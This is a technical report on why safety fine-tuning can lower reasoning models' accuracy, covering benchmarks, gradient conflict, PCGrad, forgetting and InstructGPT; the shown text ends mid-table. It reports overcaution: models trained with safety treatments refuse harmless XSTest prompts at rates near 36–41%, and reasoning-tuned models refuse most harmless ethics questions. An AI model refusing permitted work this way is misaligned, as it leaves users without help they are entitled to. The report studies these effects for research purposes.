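# Why safety fine-tuning sometimes degrades reasoning and when it need not

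## Reasoning models, safety fine-tuning and the loss in question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. The first to attract wide notice was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its weights and much of its training method. Reasoning models do far better than ordinary chat models at mathematics, science and programming. Safety fine-tuning is further training that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

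Safety fine-tuning has lowered reasoning accuracy in mathematics and science by tens of percentage points in some experiments and by almost nothing in others. Researchers call any loss of general ability through alignment training an alignment tax. This report concerns one part of it, the safety tax, which is the reasoning accuracy that a model loses through safety fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" in *Safety Tax* after an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model.

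### From raw text to a reasoning model

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in the case of DeepSeek's V3 model. The pretrained model can continue any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it to do so on examples of requests and good answers. These usually include safety examples, so an ordinary chat model already refuses most plainly harmful requests.

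Reasoning training then changes the model's weights but not its architecture. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, find no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and earlier chat models. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the final answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this method directly to a pretrained model, skipping instruction tuning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer although the training did not reward length.

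The other route is to train a model to imitate written-out chains of thought. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, on just 1,000 questions with such chains. A later version, s1.1, replaced the original chains from Google's Gemini with chains from DeepSeek-R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 is a common starting point for safety experiments.

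Neither route trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests. A program that checks a sum doesn't measure harm, and a collection of solved problems may contain no refusals. So developers often add a safety stage afterwards. Guo and colleagues ended their pipeline with a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness and correct reasoning together. The safety reward came from a separate model, which they had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. AIME accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8% during this last stage. The result is encouraging, but because the stage combined several kinds of training, the figures don't isolate the effect of the safety training.

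Academic experiments tend to use a simpler setup, training a finished reasoning model on safety data. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), the common method is to train the model to imitate safe chains of thought, and often then to use reinforcement learning to reward final answers that follow the safety rules.

### How training changes a model

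A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, written θ. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. When the task is to reproduce an example answer, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the example answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases:

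$$\nabla L(\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_n}\right)$$

Training moves the weights a little way against the gradient, and the learning rate η sets how far:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Practical optimisers refine this rule, but none of its terms protects the model's earlier abilities. A step that lowers the loss on safety examples may raise the loss on mathematics, which is called gradient conflict. Some developers therefore keep the steps very small. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model whose last training stage was a short alignment to a published charter of values. That stage used a learning rate of one ten-millionth so that the model would keep its earlier abilities.

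Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the loss above over a fixed set of example answers. These answers usually come from people or another model, so SFT can push a model towards text it would rarely produce on its own.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting too far. For one version of this stage, Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest. In an online variant, the model being trained writes all the candidate answers.

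Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The method converts rewards into advantages,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

and then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. The reward is checkable (the literature says "verifiable") when, in the words of Wang and colleagues, it comes from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". Mathematics and code allow this. Harmfulness mostly does not, and a judge model usually has to supply the safety reward.

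Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the model they can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. For a d × k matrix W, it learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is called the rank, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

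### The benchmarks

Eight tests supply most of the evidence. All of them yield percentages, and a percentage point is worth very different amounts on each.

| Benchmark | Contents | What one point means |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 competition mathematics problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer | Less than a third of a problem; one problem is worth 3.3 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology: 448 in the full set, 198 in the harder "Diamond" subset | Four or five questions of the full set, two of Diamond |
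| MATH-500 | 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics | Five problems |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems with publication dates; graders run the model's code against tests | One problem in a hundred; the total depends on the dates a study picks |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests in plain wording | One request in a hundred |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions in plain wording | Ten answers, when a study uses 1,000 questions |
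| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests in disguise, for instance inside a story or a role-play | One disguised request in a hundred |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a contrasting set of harmful ones | On the harmless part, two or three needless refusals |

AIME results deserve particular suspicion because a ten-point fall amounts to only three problems. Careful studies repeat the test and average the scores, but even then the spread is wide. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the 2025 problems eight times on an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and got a mean of 10.4% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

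A higher score means a safer model on some safety measures and a less safe one on others. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, report the share of StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak requests that a model refuses, so higher is safer. Huang and colleagues report the share of BeaverTails questions that draw a harmful answer, as judged by a moderation model, so lower is safer. XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

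### What reasoning training does to earlier refusals

The main argument for a separate safety stage is that reasoning training makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95.0% of StrongREJECT requests, but only 49.4% after reasoning training turned it into s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues compared the same two models on BeaverTails and found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. The rate rose less in two other reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to 50.7% and 29.5%.

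This can happen even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, and the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled about doubled, from 10.0% to 20.3% at 3 billion parameters and from 13.3% to 25.3% at 7 billion. A simple classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy using the models' internal activations, so the information was still present but led to refusal less often.

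This tendency is inconsistent, though. Zhu and colleagues looked for a fall in safety with reasoning intact, and found it only in those two models. Neither of their 14-billion-parameter runs met the criterion, nor did models from Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral families. Zhao and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak are mixed. The chat models refused only 11% to 20% of its disguised requests before reasoning training, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more of them afterwards (28.3%, up from 19.5%).

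Some of the loss of safety may come from generating a chain of thought rather than from the training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings at four model sizes. Unsafe final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points with the chain of thought on, though the rise in the largest model fell just short of statistical significance.

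A safety stage does not always restore all the safety lost in reasoning training. In DeepSeek's own tests, run without the external filter used in its public service, 25.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for the company's chat model V3.

### The safety tax, and what can pass for it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the tax a formal definition. Let J(θ) be a model's average score on a set of reasoning problems, θ₀ the weights just before safety training, and θ the weights after it. The safety tax is

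$$T(\theta; \theta_0) = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

If a model's score falls from 60% to 52% after safety fine-tuning, the tax is eight points. If the score rises to 63%, the tax is zero, because the definition counts only losses. The baseline is the reasoning model before safety fine-tuning, not the chat model it was trained from. Two equally able models will differ a little by chance on any short test, and since chance gains count as zero while chance losses count in full, the average measured tax will be above zero even when the true tax is zero.

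A larger difficulty is that J is based only on which answers the grader marked correct. The simplest reason for J to fall is damaged ability, where the model thinks at its usual length and gives a readable answer but is wrong more often. Three other changes produce the same drop.

Safety fine-tuning may lower scores simply by shortening the model's thinking. Safety examples with very brief thoughts could teach a model to be brief everywhere, and longer thinking can raise scores by itself. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their s1 model continue by appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems. One test is to make the fine-tuned model think longer and see whether its score recovers, but the result may be ambiguous. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a model that had learned to do mathematics within a limit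 of about 4,000 tokens. Forcing it to write more did not restore the benefit that long thinking had once brought, so a habit of brevity can become a real loss of ability.

A model can also lose points by refusing to answer. A chemistry question in GPQA can resemble a request for something dangerous, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Safety training can increase refusals sharply. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on XSTest before and after two published safety treatments, and over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath. Reasoning training may also increase refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with versions trained by SFT on chains of thought, and refusals of harmless questions about everyday ethics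 rose from 0.5% to 82.7% on average. Researchers who measure over-refusal only after safety training could therefore attribute to it refusals that were already there.

Finally, the grader may fail to find the answer. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues tested a rival model on multiple-choice questions about diagrams. The model mostly answered in prose, but the grader accepted only a bare letter, so the model scored 15.8%. With a more tolerant grader, the same outputs scored 64.3%. Answers are also missing when a model reaches the token limit while still thinking. In *Budget Internalization*, cutting off an untreated Qwen3.5 model's thinking at about 4,000 tokens and making it answer immediately raised its GPQA accuracy by 56.2 points.

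Missing answers also distort safety scores, making models look safer than they are. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of one set of harmful prompts. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as refusals would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

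## Gradient conflict and negative transfer in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once, usually by minimising the sum of their losses. The tasks can help one another when what the model learns for one is useful for another, but they can also interfere. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes the model worse at another than it would have been without that training. The safety tax is negative transfer from safety training to reasoning. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, measured negative transfer by comparing each jointly trained network with a network of the same size trained on one dataset alone.

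Researchers disagree about what causes negative transfer and how to predict it. Those who design training algorithms usually attribute it to gradient conflict, which can be illustrated with a model that has only two weights.

### A safety step in two dimensions

Suppose that the gradient of the reasoning loss is g_R = (2, 0) and the gradient of the safety loss is g_S = (−1, 2). Then

$$g_R \cdot g_S = -2, \qquad \cos(g_R, g_S) = \frac{-2}{2\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.45$$

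The inner product is negative, so the gradients conflict. A training step on safety data alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights by δ = −0.1 g_S = (0.1, −0.2). To first order, the change in a loss is the inner product of its gradient with δ:

$$\Delta L_S \approx g_S \cdot \delta = -0.5, \qquad \Delta L_R \approx g_R \cdot \delta = +0.2$$

The safety loss falls by 0.5 and the reasoning loss rises by 0.2. Gradient projection removes the part of the safety gradient that causes the rise:

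$$g_S' = g_S - \frac{g_S \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R = (-1, 2) + 0.5\,(2, 0) = (0, 2)$$

A step along the projected gradient leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order. The projected gradient keeps 80% of the safety gradient's squared length, so the safety loss still falls by 0.4, compared with 0.5 without projection. Here, projection adds half of the reasoning gradient to the safety gradient, which is similar to including some reasoning examples in the batch.

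Projection removes a share of the gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine between the two gradients. That share is 20% at a cosine of −0.45 but only 1% at −0.1, so projection changes little when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) gives this as the reason projection brought only marginal gains in training a video model on two tasks.

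The first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same during the step. A better estimate adds a curvature term:

$$\Delta L_R \approx g_R \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the reasoning loss has no curvature along the first weight and a curvature of h along the second. The original and projected steps both move the second weight by 0.2, so both add a curvature term of ½ × h × 0.04, or 0.02h, to the loss. Projection saved 0.2, so the curvature term is larger than the saving once h exceeds 10. With h = 30, the figures are as follows.

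| Step | Safety loss, first order | Reasoning loss, first order | Reasoning loss, curvature | Reasoning loss, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Projected (0, −0.2) | −0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Ten small steps in the same direction end in the same place as one large step and do the same damage, even though cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces each step's first-order damage tenfold and its curvature damage a hundredfold. Small steps help because one can measure the gradients again between them. After the projected step in the table, the reasoning gradient changes from (2, 0) to (2, −6), and its inner product with an unchanged safety gradient is −14. A method that measured the reasoning gradient only once, before training, would miss this new conflict, which recomputing the gradient would reveal. This matters for the projection methods that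 researchers have since built for safety training.

### PCGrad and its three conditions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, turned projection into a general training method called PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of every task on the current batch.
2. For each task, go through the other tasks in random order. Where the cosine with another task's gradient is negative, subtract the conflicting component as above. Otherwise change nothing.
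3. Add up the modified gradients and pass the total to the usual optimiser.

PCGrad modifies both gradients, unlike the one-sided projection above. In the example, the safety gradient becomes (0, 2) and the reasoning gradient becomes (1.6, 0.8), so their sum is (1.6, 2.8) instead of the plain sum (1, 2). The PCGrad total is a weighted sum of the original gradients, 1.5 g_R + 1.4 g_S. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks' losses, with new weights at each step.

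With a learning rate of 0.1, the PCGrad step lowers the reasoning loss by 0.32 and the safety loss by 0.40 to first order, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for the plain sum. PCGrad does better mostly because its step is 44% longer. At equal length, it would lower the reasoning loss by 0.22 and the safety loss by 0.28, which is slightly better than the plain sum on reasoning and slightly worse on safety.

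Yu and colleagues did not claim that conflict is harmful by itself. The plain sum of conflicting gradients still points downhill on the combined loss. Their hypothesis was that harm comes from three conditions occurring together, which they called the "tragic triad":

- The gradients conflict, so their cosine is negative.
- The gradients differ greatly in size, so one task dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues measured similarity in size by Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as they diverge.
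- The combined loss curves sharply upwards along the combined gradient. A first-order estimate then exaggerates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

One of their theorems gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step on two tasks leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary step would. The cosine between the two gradients must be at most −Φ, where Φ measures how similar their lengths are, and the curvature and learning rate must both be large. The worked example doesn't meet the first condition, because its gradients are almost equally long (Φ is 0.99) and their cosine is only −0.45. If the reasoning gradient were ten times longer, Φ would drop to 0.22 and the example would meet that condition.

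The learning-rate condition is restrictive, because the rate must be at least 2/M, where M is the greatest curvature the loss can have. Another theorem in the same paper shows that PCGrad converges on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but only for rates up to 1/M, and it may stop early at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The promised improvement over ordinary training therefore applies to steps large enough to overshoot, and it gives little reason to expect a benefit when fine-tuning with very small steps.

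PCGrad still performed well in experiments. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% in a set of 50. With ordinary training, a single network learned fewer than half in either set. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the set of 10 and 15 million more for the set of 50. On CIFAR-100, an image collection that Yu and colleagues divided into 20 classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a specialised architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On the robot tasks, keeping only PCGrad's change to the gradient's direction did worse than the full method, and keeping only its change to the gradient's length did much worse.

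### The case for a plain weighted sum

In 2022 two groups argued that much of this progress came from weak baselines. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other specialised optimisers with simply minimising the unweighted sum of the losses. They gave every method the same standard protections against overfitting: dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), a penalty on large weights, and stopping training at the best validation score. They chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, which several earlier papers had not done.

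No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World. PCGrad's average on the 50 Meta-World robot tasks was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but not significantly so. PCGrad was also much slower, because it computes a separate gradient for every task. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, it took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. A run on the 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

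They argued that the specialised optimisers act as regularisers, meaning that they reduce overfitting. Training on the plain sum of the losses quickly brought the training loss of every CelebA task close to its minimum, so the tasks were not preventing one another from being learned. The difficulty was performing well on new images. They also tested GradDrop, an optimiser that randomly discards gradient entries to reduce clashes of sign between tasks. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which is evidence against the idea that resolving conflict was what helped.

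Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion by training small translation models from English into French and one other language. They kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates at each setting, training 54 models for each language pair. The best of these form a Pareto front, the set of results where one task cannot improve without the other getting worse. None of the specialised optimisers, including PCGrad, did better than this front. For English into French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a weighting of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages, and the specialised optimisers did not match them.

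Xin and colleagues also showed how easily a method can falsely appear better. Many papers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of those three rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the final score as the random seed did. On CelebA, Xin and colleagues measured a test error of 9.23% for a weighted sum and 9.35% for PCGrad, but four other papers reported PCGrad errors ranging from 8.69% to 10.01% on the same dataset. Safety researchers face the same risk when they compare a new method with ordinary fine-tuning at a single learning rate.

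The two critiques differ on whether equal weights are sufficient. Kurin and colleagues found that they were, whereas Xin and colleagues found on a street-scene benchmark that most of the best results came from giving one task a weight below 0.2. Royer and colleagues later found that the best weights were rarely equal. Finding good weights takes a lot of compute when there are many tasks, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes doing so efficiently as a major open challenge. With only a reasoning loss and a safety loss, though, there is just one ratio to tune.

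Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave the most substantial reply in favour of specialised optimisers in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They studied two-layer linear networks too narrow to fit every task at once and proved that minimising a weighted sum of the task losses generally cannot reach every point on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. It tends to miss the balanced solutions. They then trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict three torques of a robot arm. With 100,000 random weightings, the results clustered around solutions that did well on one or two of the tasks, while two versions of a specialised optimiser called MGDA found balanced solutions.

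This limitation is real but probably does not matter for the safety tax. For a network with one hidden unit, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two with a negative inner product. This is always possible with two tasks, so the problem first appears with three. It also disappears when the network is wide enough to fit all the tasks. Hu and colleagues did not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments, and called for a theory to explain why weighted sums work so well in practice.

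McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, including Yu, reran PCGrad on the robot benchmark in *Meta-World+* (2025). Its success rate was 70.5% on the 10-task set and 45.8% on the 50-task set, compared with the published 90% and 70%. They attributed the gap to a change in the benchmark, whose original version is no longer available. PCGrad was still one of the two best methods on the 10 tasks and beat the ordinary multi-task baseline. On the 50 tasks, its lead was much smaller under a newer reward scheme that keeps the rewards for different tasks on similar scales. This fits the claim that unequal gradient sizes cause much of the harm, and suggests that simple rescaling can remove part of it.

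Gradient conflict has also been a poor predictor of final performance. Royer and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from joint training, in some cases turning a loss into a gain, although the amount of conflict hardly changed with network size. Changing the task weights also had little effect on conflict, although it affected accuracy considerably. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reports that conflict slows the reduction of the training loss, but finds no clear link between that slowdown and performance on new examples.

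All of these experiments had data for every task throughout training. Safety fine-tuning usually includes no reasoning data, which amounts to giving reasoning a weight of zero. In Xin and colleagues' terms, this selects one end of the trade-off curve without trying any of the weights in between.

### When safety training comes last

In joint training, if a step damages reasoning, the reasoning loss rises and its gradient grows, so the next steps counteract the damage. In the worked example, the reasoning gradient after the projected step was (2, −6), and a training step on reasoning data would have moved the second weight most of the way back to its previous value, or past it. Sequential training lacks this correction because no reasoning data are present. Losing an earlier ability through later training on something else is called catastrophic forgetting.

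Sequential training also changes which term of the expansion matters. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, considered a network that has finished learning its first task. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the first-order term drops out:

$$\Delta L_R \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max} \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

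Here δ is the total change in the weights during the second stage, and λ_max is the greatest curvature in any direction. If the reasoning gradient in the earlier example is set to (0, 0) and h is still 30, the safety gradient has nothing to conflict with, so projection leaves it unchanged. The step still raises the reasoning loss by 0.6, and the upper bound on the increase is 0.75. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the bound is usually much looser in a network with many weights, because δ rarely points in the direction of greatest curvature.

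They tested the idea by training small networks on one version of a handwritten-digit task and then another. Dropout, small batches and a high initial learning rate that later decays are all thought to lead a network to flatter minima. Forgetting on their measure was 1.6 when training on both tasks used these settings and 19.4 when neither did. Using them only for the first task helped more than using them only for the second, reducing forgetting to 4.8 rather than 12.5.

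Researchers working on larger models now often assume the first-order term is negligible. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) assumes this for language models after long pretraining, and *PLATE* (2026) assumes it for well-trained models in general. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the term in small image classifiers. When the old task was well learned and forgetting was slow, its remaining gradient was 4% to 7% as long as the new task's, and the first-order term made up 25% to 35% of the estimated damage after 20 steps. In a network that had only half learned the old task, with 78% accuracy, the remaining gradient was 94% as long as the new task's, and the first-order share rose to 57%. Curvature therefore accounted for most of the estimated damage to a well-learned task, but the first-order term was not negligible.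 These networks had fewer than 300,000 weights, and the proportions could be quite different in a language model.

A reasoning model can be near a minimum of one loss but not of another. After SFT on a small set of chains of thought, such as the 1,000 used for s1, the gradient on those chains is probably small, but the gradient on solutions from a textbook or another model may still be large. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and a developer may stop while the reward is still rising, before the model reaches a maximum. GRPO's gradient leaves out the questions that the model always answers correctly, which are the ones on which its accuracy can fall furthest. Measuring conflict with GRPO gradients could therefore miss the abilities that safety training puts at risk.

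Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this theory on a language model in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a capability task and then a safety task, or in the reverse order, with 2,261 examples of each. The capability tasks were grade-school science (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without social bias (BBQ) and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). In each cell below, the first number is the drop in accuracy on the capability task, in percentage points, when safety training came second. The second number is the drop on the safety task when capability training came second. Negative numbers are gains.

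| | ToxiGen | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 / 6.9 | 1.0 / 43.5 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 / 4.0 | 16.9 / 46.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 9.3 / 38.1 | 7.4 / 13.5 | −1.0 / 4.4 |

Safety performance fell more than capability performance in all nine pairs. Ung and colleagues estimated that the maximum curvature after the first task was markedly higher for ToxiGen and BBQ than for the capability tasks. Across tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, but that figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as expected from the distance term in the bound.

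The capability losses are more relevant to the safety tax, and they are hard to explain by curvature alone. The same model, trained on CommonsenseQA, lost nothing after two of the safety tasks and 16.9 points after the third. Its curvature was identical each time, so the difference must come from the second stage of training. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has only yes-or-no questions, the model fell 9.3 points, from 61% to 52%, barely better than guessing. None of these tasks involved a long chain of thought, and none of the safety tasks consisted of refusals, so the table is better evidence for the general mechanism than for the size of any safety tax.

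*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports the same pattern in other networks. With the first task held fixed, forgetting varied widely depending on the second task, and the size of the first gradient on the second task strongly predicted it. In SFT, that gradient tends to be large when the model assigns low probability to the example answers. Two safety datasets with the same purpose could therefore damage the same reasoning model to very different degrees.

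The expansion also describes the loss only near the starting weights, so the bound no longer holds if training moves the weights far enough. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) examines networks that do move that far and still finds more forgetting where the loss is more sharply curved. High curvature may therefore still be a useful warning sign of forgetting, even where the formula no longer predicts the right amount.

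### Penalties based on Fisher information

If curvature causes the damage, a natural remedy is to discourage movement in the sharply curved directions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, does this one weight at a time. Applied to safety fine-tuning, it would minimise

$$L_S(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

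where θ₀ is the reasoning model before safety training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, averaged over reasoning examples. It squares each example's gradient before averaging, so it stays positive even at a minimum. If one problem has a gradient of +3 for some weight and another has −3, the average gradient is zero but the Fisher information is 9. Near a well-fitted minimum it approximates the second derivative of the loss, and the penalty then approximates the curvature term in the expansion. The developer needs reasoning data only once, to estimate F before safety training begins.

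At the minimum in the two-weight example, F would be about (0, 30), so the penalty would let the first weight move freely and hold back the second. Projection in the original example did the opposite, cancelling the movement of the first weight and keeping that of the second. Both are sensible, because projection was responding to a steep slope along the first weight, while the penalty responds to sharp curvature along the second. The penalty would slow safety training considerably here, since the second weight supplied 0.4 of the 0.5 fall in the safety loss. When the safety gradient points mainly in directions that matter for reasoning, no penalty can protect reasoning without slowing safety training.

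Kwapong tested how well the EWC penalty predicts forgetting, without using it to prevent forgetting. When forgetting was fast and the old task was well learned, the size of the penalty during the first 20 steps on a new task had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.84 with the networks' eventual forgetting. The correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.58 when forgetting was slow. A measure that also used the new task's gradient and curvature did better in the slow case, at 0.70 to 0.81, but failed when the old task was only half learned.

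One can also restrict movement in advance instead of penalising it. *PLATE* derives a bound on forgetting like that of Mirzadeh and colleagues, but counts only the curvature in the directions the update can take. The bound is small if those directions avoid the sharply curved ones, which are hard to identify without data from the old task. LoRA also confines each update to a few directions, but the standard method does not choose them to avoid high curvature.

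## InstructGPT, and the remedies of mixing data and averaging weights

Mixing some of the old data into training and averaging the weights from before and after training are both simpler remedies than elastic weight consolidation. Researchers tried both on chat models years before anyone measured a safety tax on a reasoning model, and they still use them as baselines for newer methods.

### Early measurements of an alignment tax

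*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the worry behind the term, which is that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". The group, at Anthropic, first left the models' weights unchanged and placed a 4,600-word prompt before each input. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It made small models write worse Python code, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes. Changing the format of the test questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

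They then trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, a technique they called context distillation. The new model learns to behave without the prompt as the old one did with it, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. This also cost a little on LAMBADA. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment training might cost more, and within months OpenAI had published an example.

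### What InstructGPT lost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 by SFT on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked answers from the model, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This way of learning from human rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

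Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But InstructGPT's training lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and use F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

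| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
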